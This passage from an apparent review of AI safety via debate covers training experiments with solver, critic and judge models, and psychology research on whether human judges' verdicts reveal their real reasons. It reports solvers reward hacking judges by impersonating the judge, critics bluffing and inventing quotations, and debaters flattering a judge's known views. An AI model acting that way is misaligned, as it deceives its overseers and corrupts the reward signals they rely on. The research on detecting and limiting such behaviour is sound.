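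Using the same model for both sides keeps the debaters equally capable, but speaking first or last can still give one side an advantage. A large advantage can stop learning altogether. If the critic wins all eight votes against every solution, each solution earns 0, the same as the average, so the rewards don't distinguish the solver's better solutions from its worse ones.

Splitting the reward in proportion to votes also discourages the gambles that losing debaters are tempted to take when only winning counts. Suppose a critic can make a careful objection that always gets three of the eight votes, or a bluff that gets six votes a quarter of the time and none otherwise. If the majority's choice gets the whole reward, the careful objection never wins and the bluff wins 25% of the time. If the reward is the share of votes, the careful objection earns 0.375 and the bluff averages 0.19. But splitting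 the reward won't help if most bluffs persuade the judge.

### Anthropic's runs in 2023

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2 to argue about the QuALITY stories, which the model judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had often failed to engage with each other. The reward came from the scores the judge gave the two answers before converting them into probabilities. If the judge scored one answer 1.5 and the other 0.5, the first debater received +1 and the second −1.

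Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time by showing it the correct answers. On 500 questions that neither model had trained on, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 steps and to 77.7% after 50. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%, even with the same training, so the arguments helped the judge.

However, the debaters' skill was not strongly linked to the judge's accuracy. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from teaching the judge to read arguments. Irving and colleagues had warned against testing debate by training the debaters and judge together, because this training requires knowing the truth, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Radhakrishnan's longer-term plan avoided this by training a judge on questions with known answers, then freezing it while debaters trained on a new task. He also listed experiments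 with human judges as a next step.

### Training on recorded human verdicts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, came closer to the 2018 proposal. They trained GPT-4 Turbo on 851 debates and 760 consultancies to predict the verdicts that people had given in earlier experiments. About 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. Without this training, the model was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time.

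The debater was a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, which first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories. At each of its two turns it wrote two alternative statements, giving the judge four possible debates to score.

Suppose the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer is 70% and 50% in the two debates that begin with statement A, and 40% and 20% in the two that begin with statement B. The statements' average scores are 0.6 and 0.3. Arnesen and colleagues turned the difference into a target for training with the formula that reward models use, after multiplying it by 7:

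P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−7(0.6 − 0.3)) ≈ 89%

Training then shifted the debater towards preferring A by about that much. The multiplier controls how strongly a given difference in the judge's confidence affects the debater.

The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. The judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with trained debaters than with untrained ones, although training did not reward them for making the judge accurate. Training consultants the same way brought no such gain. Debaters learned to quote about twice as much from the story, while consultants learned to quote less, and their second statements mostly repeated the quotations from their first.

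Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, averaging over different stages of training:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing a case for both answers. Replies added little, and debates with one turn worked as well as debates with two. Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to make debate work, but either these debaters didn't refute each other well or their refutations didn't affect the judge.

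### A critic for mathematics problems

Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder questions. They trained a solver about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private collection of competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The solver was slightly less accurate than the judge at first but soon overtook it.

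They compared debate with two other ways of computing the reward. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, a program compared the solver's answer with the correct answer, which shows roughly the best result the judge-based methods could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Model judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Model judge, with critic | 74.7% |
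| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with a model judge alone and training with true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

This is a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this figure is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. The comparison uses four debate runs with different word limits or instructions, three runs without a critic and one run with true answers.

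The critic made a more important difference after the peak. Without one, the solver's accuracy fell even as its reward kept rising, whereas with one, accuracy levelled off near its peak. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to find each run's peak, but developers working on questions without known answers would have to stop training at some arbitrary point. Without a critic, they might stop long after the solver had begun to get worse.

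### How reliable the judge stayed

To see why accuracy fell, Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Simple accuracy would be misleading. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 75% of the time but gives the solver no incentive to produce correct solutions.

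Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily as the solver learned to fool the judge. The solver wrote comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, some declaring the solution correct. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The solver also took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. The judge's evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

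With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer. The solver stopped impersonating others, though it still took shortcuts. The judge kept working through solutions step by step.

Tricks that fool a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems. The solver trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, while the solver trained on the judge's verdicts had a smaller gap in reward between the two. A remark that fools the judge about one problem can fool it about the next, but knowing how to solve a geometry problem may not help with algebra. A few exploitable verdicts are therefore more damaging than one would expect from their number.

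Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared. They matched solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training, because the win rate in self-play can stay constant while both players change. The critic stopped clearly improving after about a quarter of the run and the solver after about 40%, and neither seemed to cycle. But this game is less prone to the honesty cycle than one in which both debaters choose an answer, because the critic gets its reward by attacking solutions, so training always encourages it to find flaws.

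### Limiting what the critic can say

These results depended on the word limits for critiques. In the early trials without them, the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, and accuracy was similar under each. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate again, but the solver's accuracy did not collapse. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

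Even short critiques became less honest. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even though it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps, but also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

Kenton and colleagues accept this to a degree. They compare the critic to a lawyer who has to make the strongest possible case whatever the truth, and say that even a lying critic can be part of a working debate if the solver becomes more accurate. But they had hoped the critic would do better than insist, in bold type and capital letters, that solutions contained catastrophic errors.

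They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic now mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Preliminary trials with the stronger judge showed no benefit from a reply. The benefit with the weaker judge differs from Arnesen and colleagues' result, perhaps because a very weak judge has a greater need for someone to contradict the critic.

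In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. It complied at first, though it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it learned to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions received more reward, and its peak performance was about the same as before. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned deceptive habits in earlier training might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

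### Critics that object to everything

Wells and colleagues ran similar experiments with a less reassuring result. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of a standard mathematics test. In one version the critic had a single turn, after the solution. A longer version added a reply from the solver and a second turn for the critic.

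The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for example by calling it incomplete or saying it didn't qualify as a proof. In the longer version, it learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 steps of this version, the judge became much less accurate, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, showed the same pattern more slowly.

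The solver still became more accurate. With the weak judge, its accuracy was between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on true answers. The solver can improve even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, because it learns from differences in reward. Suppose the judge accepts 15% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution is then three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. The signal disappears only when the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often.

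Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for getting solutions rejected and always gave it the last word. They suggest penalising critics when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would solve the problem or just lead critics to subtler tricks.

The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

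| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the solver at the start | Largely within the solver's ability |
| Solver's private reasoning | No such limit reported | Up to 768 tokens |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens |
| Last word | Critic, or solver in some runs | Critic |
| Repetition | Several runs of the main comparison | Results shown for one run of each type |

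Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They suspect that Wells and colleagues had to limit the solver's reasoning because it could already solve most of the problems. Harder problems give the solver more to learn and the critic more real errors to find. When nearly every solution is correct, a critic rewarded for rejections gains little from honest criticism.

The word limits and the judges probably matter too. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, their critic also started bluffing, even with short critiques. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. Both experiments show that a critic will make unfounded objections if the judge rewards them, but they differ on how much this damages the judge's reliability.

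It is also unclear how much the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, debates with an untrained critic worked no better than having no critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by having a model write up to 20 solutions and keeping the one the judge preferred. Without a critic, this made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed the problem, and also selecting the best critiques brought no statistically significant gain. The study used only ten coding questions. Training also sometimes uncovers strategies that a model would almost never try by chance, which selecting from 20 attempts can't do.

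### When a critic helps a weak judge

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied the quality of the verdicts directly, without training any debaters. A strong model solved coding problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether its answers were correct. In some cases the judge read arguments from both the solver and a critic, which was free to agree with the solver. In others it read only the solver's defense of its answer.

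The paper scores judges on how well they identify both correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer. The last column shows how many points the critic added to this score.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the judge could solve | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
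| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |

The two small changes weren't statistically significant. Simpler instructions reduced the gain in the first row to 7.3 points, so their wording also affects the result.

Where critics helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the solver for bad reasoning, which is worse than withholding a reward for a correct answer. Removing the debaters' replies made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit.

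According to the paper, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. Neither condition held in the pairings without a gain. The judges checked answers much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objections as if they were testimony.

In a June 2026 revision of their post, which added mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues said instead that debate helps judges above a certain level of ability. The coding results fit this, since only the strongest judge benefited. But the ability to solve a task can't be the right measure across subjects, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the logic puzzles and still benefited. There are too few pairings to be confident in either explanation.

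Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have stuck too closely to its first verdict, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from. Developers can therefore make a critic better at classifying solutions without making the judge much more accurate.

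### What model judges can show about human reasons

No published training run seems to have had people judge the debates as training went on. Kenton and colleagues and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* both review earlier training runs, and neither mentions such a run. Arnesen and colleagues came closest, but their judge model learned from verdicts that people had given before the debaters' training began. Nobody showed the trained debaters' arguments to people to check whether the judge model still predicted human verdicts.

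The existing runs show that models can learn this game, that an opponent can protect a judge from some kinds of reward hacking, and that critics find weaknesses for themselves. Developers can also use such runs to find bad rules with little effort. If a rule lets critics win over a model judge just by arguing forcefully, developers should fix it before spending human judges' time on it.

The benefits are harder to transfer to human judges. Much of what the critic prevented in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was the solver pretending to be the judge. Few people would mistake a solver's note that "the judge is convinced" for their own opinion, so a critic that suppresses this trick would do less for a human judge. People have other weaknesses, and human and model judges already respond differently to the same debates. Arnesen and colleagues found that debaters' success with their trained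 judge closely matched their success with GPT-4o, which had no such training. This suggests that the debaters hadn't just learned one model's quirks, but both judges were models from the same developer.

Debates about mathematics also don't show what debate was supposed to reveal about human values. A solution is correct whatever the judge cares about, so training can succeed without the debaters learning anything about people's reasons. Kenton and colleagues see a different role for human judgment, with people writing the rules of the debate and auditing the results while models give the verdicts. That could work well for checking a proof, but to judge a question about what someone wants, the model would need to have learned that person's values elsewhere.

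A judge trained on human verdicts gets closer to human reasons, but a verdict records only who won, not why. Suppose people choosing between bicycles usually picked the one whose debater cited more facts, because that debater tended to mention something they cared about. A model could predict most of their choices by counting facts. Debaters trained on its verdicts would learn to list as many facts as possible, including ones no buyer cares about, and the mistake would be hard to notice because the model had predicted people's choices well.

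## Do winning arguments show the reasons people hold?

Suppose a judge picks Bali after reading the holiday debate, which ended with a point about expedited passport service. She may have picked it because the passport problem was solved, because she had wanted Bali since reading the two answers, or because she tends to side with whoever speaks last. Her verdict records only that Bali won, so a developer who wants to learn her reasons needs another way to tell these apart.

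Asking for her opinion after different statements, as Irving and colleagues suggest, would narrow down what influenced her. Suppose she gives Bali a 70% chance of being the better choice at the start, 20% after the passport objection and 75% after the reply. Both statements seem to have influenced her, but the reply worked only because of the objection before it, since expedited passports matter little to someone who isn't worried about her passport. The figures also don't show whether she responded to what a statement claims or to its tone, length or place in the debate.

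Her main reason may not appear in the transcript at all, because a transcript mostly shows what the debaters disagreed about and predicted they could win. Bali looked better at first because it sounds warmer. If the Alaska debater predicts that it would lose an argument about warmth, it will avoid the subject, and the Bali debater may have no need to raise it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* shows a larger part of the debate tree, with branches about jet lag, the cost of the flight and a business call at an awkward hour on the first day. Any of these could matter more to a particular judge than her passport.

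This wouldn't be a problem in the bicycle example, where Askell expects the opponent to concede once the buyer has heard about the hills. A short debate that ended this way would show which reason decides the matter for her. But the opponent would have to predict correctly that no further argument would change her mind. A debater trained on many judges learns what usually wins, so it may give up an argument that would have convinced this buyer.

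### What people say moved them

If developers asked judges to explain their verdicts, the explanations might leave out what actually influenced the judges. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people often can't say what influenced them, and added several small experiments of their own.

In one of these, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked about position directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

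In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, then named the first example of a given category that came to mind. Learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students gave other reasons for their answers, such as "My mother uses Tide". When asked directly, about a third said the word pairs had probably affected them, but these reports didn't match the real effects. Across the eight expected answers, the number of students who reported an influence ranged from 0% to 244% of the number Nisbett and Wilson estimated had been influenced.

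In the experiment most relevant to debate, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the whole scene, and others read versions that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Average ratings of the scene's emotional impact differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the passages only afterwards predicted nearly the same effects. Nisbett and Wilson infer that people explain their reactions with general ideas about what ought to affect a reader, which don't depend on having read the passage.

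Their theory allows for accurate reports. People should be right about what influenced them when the influence is easy to notice and is something they expect to have an effect. The argument "Your passport won't arrive in time" fits this description, so a judge who says the passport decided the matter may well be right. Speaking order and tone fit it poorly, and few judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates recognised the manipulative styles.

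The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, though most of their own guesses about what would influence people also failed. The Updike comparison could have missed a modest effect. If half the readers saw each passage and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the experiment couldn't rule out an effect of about half a point. It also compared averages. If the crib passage strengthened the scene for some readers and weakened it for others, the average could stay the same even though many individual reports were correct.

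*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers who use the stocking experiment have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might report correctly that she compared the fabrics and found the last pair smoothest, without knowing that its position made it seem smoother. That would be a fair defence of the shopper's introspection, but it doesn't help a developer much, because a debater can learn to exploit an influence like position whether or not the judge knows about it.

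### Reasons for choices people didn't make

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations of their own choices. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 cases, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Researchers call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

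*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped choices didn't differ significantly from the reasons they gave for their real ones on measures such as certainty, detail and emotion. A developer who collected judges' explanations would therefore have trouble spotting the invented ones by reading them.

People may have few reasons for their judgments of attractiveness to begin with. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions instead. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then came off the page, which reversed the wording of two statements but not the ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor emails on a large scale to fight crime now appeared to have agreed that it should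 be permitted to. The experimenter asked participants to read their answers aloud and explain them.

About half of the reversals went uncorrected, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The accepted reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points, so at least some of the people who accepted them had an opinion to begin with. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was near either end of the scale, but they still missed almost a third of these. Those who thought their moral opinions were strong in general were no more likely to notice.

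These participants' arguments may have expressed real concerns. Someone who cares about both privacy and catching criminals can find it easy to argue for either side. But the arguments couldn't all have been the reasons for the original ratings, so a fluent argument from a judge is weak evidence of how she weighs one concern against another.

### How blind were they?

Choice-blindness experiments count a swap as undetected when the participant doesn't mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice more than they say. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture eight times. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pictures had been swapped, participants identified 84%, including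 more than four in five of those they hadn't objected to. Their pupils had also widened more at swapped pictures than at their real choices, even when they said nothing.

A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces like those in earlier studies, gives less support to the idea that people knew about the swaps all along. Participants objected to 60% of the swaps, but later identified only 29% of those they had not objected to. Their pupils still widened at the unchallenged swaps, though pupils can widen from surprise even when the person doesn't know what has changed.

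Grassi and colleagues cast doubt on the claim that people don't know what they chose, but they do less to show that people's explanations are reliable. Ten participants in the first experiment never objected to a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. A judge who thinks developers expect an explanation might also make one up, which would mislead them even if she could have given her real reasons.

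How often people correct false feedback also depends heavily on the experiment's design. *Depolarizing American voters* gave participants false feedback on their political opinions, and they corrected 12% of the changes in one experiment and 41% in another. The first experiment used a paper trick that people had no reason to suspect, and the second used a procedure less like a magic trick. We can't use a single percentage to estimate how often judges would misreport their reasons, and none of these participants was judging a debate.

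### Which arguments tend to convince readers

Another way to study convincing reasons is to look at which arguments win. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which Argument Is More Convincing?*, collected judgments of about 16,000 pairs of arguments from online debates. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same issue, so readers could compare them without choosing a side. Readers didn't always agree, and the researchers cleaned the data partly by checking that if readers preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C. A program trained on some topics predicted the preferred argument on other topics 76% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

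Some of what makes an argument convincing carries over from one topic to another. This could be clear writing or the use of examples, but not a fact about passports. In *What Makes a Convincing Argument?* (2016), Habernal and Gurevych used about 26,000 written explanations from readers to label the strengths and flaws of arguments. The labels help show what readers value in an argument, but they rely on the kind of self-report that Nisbett and Wilson question.

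Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) studied people who had changed their minds in *Winning Arguments*. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly acknowledge replies that change their view. The researchers compared similar replies to the same post and found that wording helped predict which one succeeded, especially how its words related to those of the original post. The amount of back-and-forth and the order in which people joined the discussion also mattered.

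These patterns could mean that style persuades people, but a reply may also use different words from the original post because it raises something the poster hadn't considered. People who post on ChangeMyView have also asked to be challenged, which not every judge would welcome. To learn whether a particular statement changed verdicts, researchers have to show the same debate with and without it.

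### Taking a statement out

A removal test for the holiday debate could randomly assign 200 judges to two groups of 100. The first group reads the question and the two answers, Alaska and Bali, and picks a winner. The second group does the same, but also reads the Alaska debater's statement that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. After giving their verdicts, the judges in the second group read the reply that expedited service takes only two weeks, and decide again. The results here are invented.

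| What the judges had read | Chose Alaska |
|---|---|
| The two answers only | 30 of 100 |
| The answers and the passport statement | 70 of 100 |
| The same group, after the reply about expedited service | 45 of 100 |

The difference between the first two rows measures the effect of a convincing reason. The passport statement moved about 40 verdicts in 100 towards Alaska, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27 to 53. Some of this shift could come from seeing any confident statement. To check, the researchers could give another 100 judges an irrelevant remark of the same length, such as that Alaska is the largest American state. If 40 of these judges chose Alaska, only 30 of the 40 points would come from what the passport statement claimed.

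The last row is relevant to endorsed reasons because it shows what remains after an objection. Of the 40 extra verdicts for Alaska, 25 disappeared, leaving 15 more than in the group that never read about passports. Perhaps some judges doubted that the service was reliable or thought it cost too much. They would need to hear the best replies to those worries before we could say they endorsed the passport problem as a reason. The first group should also vote twice, in case people change their minds just because they are asked again.

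The reply about expedited service shows that the passport can arrive in time, but not that the judge has stopped caring about travelling on the planned date. Another reply in the tree, that she can reschedule the holiday, tests that concern directly. If she still chooses Alaska, she probably does care about the date. The two replies might change equally many verdicts, but a developer would learn quite different things about her values from them.

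Neither comparison identifies any judge's operative reason. Suppose that 60 of the 70 judges who chose Alaska say the passport decided it. If the statement drove nobody away from Alaska, about 30 of the 70 would have chosen it anyway, so at least 20 of the 60 named something that made no difference to their verdict. They may still be right about what moved them. A judge who would otherwise have chosen Alaska for its bears may never have thought about bears once she read that Bali was impossible. The test also can't show which 40 verdicts the statement changed, because nobody can read the debate for the first time both with and without it.

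Researchers could get a better idea of the reasons behind a judge's choices by following the same judge through many of them. If she picks the warmer of two destinations in 45 cases out of 50, whatever the debaters say about culture or cost, warmth is probably one of her reasons, even if she never mentions it. This method takes many verdicts per person and would miss reasons that come up rarely, such as a friend's wedding in Anchorage.

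### Bias tests for questions of value

Accuracy can be scored only against a correct answer, and many questions about what people value have no answer that everybody accepts. The tests that Irving and his co-authors proposed, on moral questions in 2018 and on CVs with randomly assigned names in 2019, avoid this problem by looking for a bias that most people would reject. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that the CV test has only a partial source of truth. Nobody knows whether a given applicant deserves a call, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't decide it.

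The CV test is a removal test that removes the name. Suppose judges who read no debate would call back 60% of applicants with white-sounding names and 48% of the others. The name then influences their decisions, though few would report this and fewer would defend it. If the gap shrinks from 12 points to 2 after a debate, the debate has weakened an operative reason that the judges don't endorse, which is close to the best result debate could produce on a question of value.

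A smaller gap would still need explaining. Judges may have recognised the bias and rejected it, or they may have avoided a verdict that would look racist to the researchers. Having judges decide in private would help separate these two explanations. The gap could also shrink because a debate about work experience gave judges something more relevant to consider. That would be a good outcome, but it wouldn't show that anyone had reflected on the name.

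The human experiments on stories and technology didn't test either proposal. Rahman and colleagues came closer by using contested claims, but a contested claim can still have a factual answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied debates on subjective questions in *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They recorded which position each language model preferred, then described a judge with the opposite view and let the model choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side. They were more persuasive when defending the positions they had originally preferred, but in direct comparisons, their arguments against those preferences were rated higher in quality.

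This is a problem for letting debaters choose their own answers to questions of value. If both debaters know that the judge favours surveillance, both may defend it, and she would then hear no argument against it. Her verdict would reflect which debater flattered her opinion better. Assigning one debater to each side would make sure she hears an objection. The main argument against assigning sides in training was that it requires someone to defend a falsehood, but that isn't true of these questions.

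### Judges who go on disagreeing

Some disagreements will outlast any debate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that work by Graham and colleagues could help predict which ones would survive even reflective equilibrium. Graham and colleagues argue that political views differ because people give different weights to the same basic moral concerns. A debater can't refute the weight someone gives a concern the way it can refute a factual claim, such as one about passports.

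Verdicts make such disagreements hard to see. Suppose 60% of verdicts favour privacy over surveillance. Perhaps every judge is torn and would choose privacy six times out of ten. Or perhaps 60% of judges always choose privacy and the other 40% always choose surveillance. In both cases, two judges picked at random agree this often:

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

A reward model fitted to the verdicts also gives privacy the same lead in both cases, about 0.4 points under the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Developers can distinguish the cases by asking the same judges again some weeks later. A settled judge will always repeat her earlier verdict, but a torn one will do so only 52% of the time.

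The difference between a torn judge and two settled groups of judges matters because a better argument might still help the torn judge. With two settled groups, further training would mostly teach debaters to address the larger one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that a system facing such a disagreement could choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right. The system needs a record of the disagreement to do that, so developers would have to keep each judge's verdict, not just the majority's.

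### The case that debate brings out endorsed reasons

A reason counts as endorsed only if it survives the best objections, and debate rewards an opponent for finding them. When the debaters are strong, their failure to raise an objection is also some evidence that no good one exists. Questionnaires don't test people's reasons this way.

The studies of introspection are also a weaker objection than they seem. They show that people are poor at reconstructing why they made a choice, but people can endorse a reason without doing that. Once someone has reminded the bicycle buyer that she hasn't ridden up hills in years, she can decide whether she wants to without knowing whether her friend's red bike influenced her. She can endorse riding up hills as a reason even if the debate gave her the idea.

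Hall and colleagues' participants also faced nobody who disagreed with them. The experimenters had promised not to judge or argue with their opinions. An opposing debater who could see the original ratings would have pointed out that the participants had said the opposite a few minutes before, and most would presumably have noticed.

Askell also hopes that judges will improve as they go. When a judge corrects a bias that a debater has pointed out, her later verdicts become better training data, and debaters trained on them are better at helping her. On this view, it hardly matters that her original reasons were muddled, because developers want the corrected ones.

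### The case that it brings out only what persuades

The opponent looks for the objection that wins, which may not be the one a thoughtful person most needs to hear. If judges respond more to a vivid story than to a sound comparison of costs, both debaters will learn to tell vivid stories, and the reasons that survive will be those with the best stories. Training therefore doesn't guarantee the good objections that the definition of an endorsed reason assumes.

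A judge who keeps her opinion after hearing an objection may not have thought about the objection either. She may have stopped paying attention, or be defending her verdict because she has already given it. The removal test has the same weakness, since some of the 45 judges who still chose Alaska could simply have not wanted to change their answer.

Hall and colleagues' results are most worrying on questions where both sides have reasonable arguments. Suppose one debate about email surveillance starts with a journalist whose source the police exposed, and another starts with a child whom the police found by reading a kidnapper's messages. The same judge might oppose surveillance after the first debate and support it after the second, and keep her view against every objection in each. Both reasons would count as ones she endorsed, even though the debaters' choice of where to start had decided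 which one she adopted.

An opponent can reduce this danger by bringing up the other story, but it can't tell her how much weight to give each. If the order of the stories still changes her verdict, the verdict isn't evidence of a settled preference she had before the debate. The case that winning arguments show reasons she endorses is therefore much stronger when the dispute is about something she can check, such as how long it takes to get a passport. The objection then gives her a fact that is true in whatever order she hears it. When the dispute is about how much two things matter to her, she has only her own reaction to go on, which the debaters have learned to influence.
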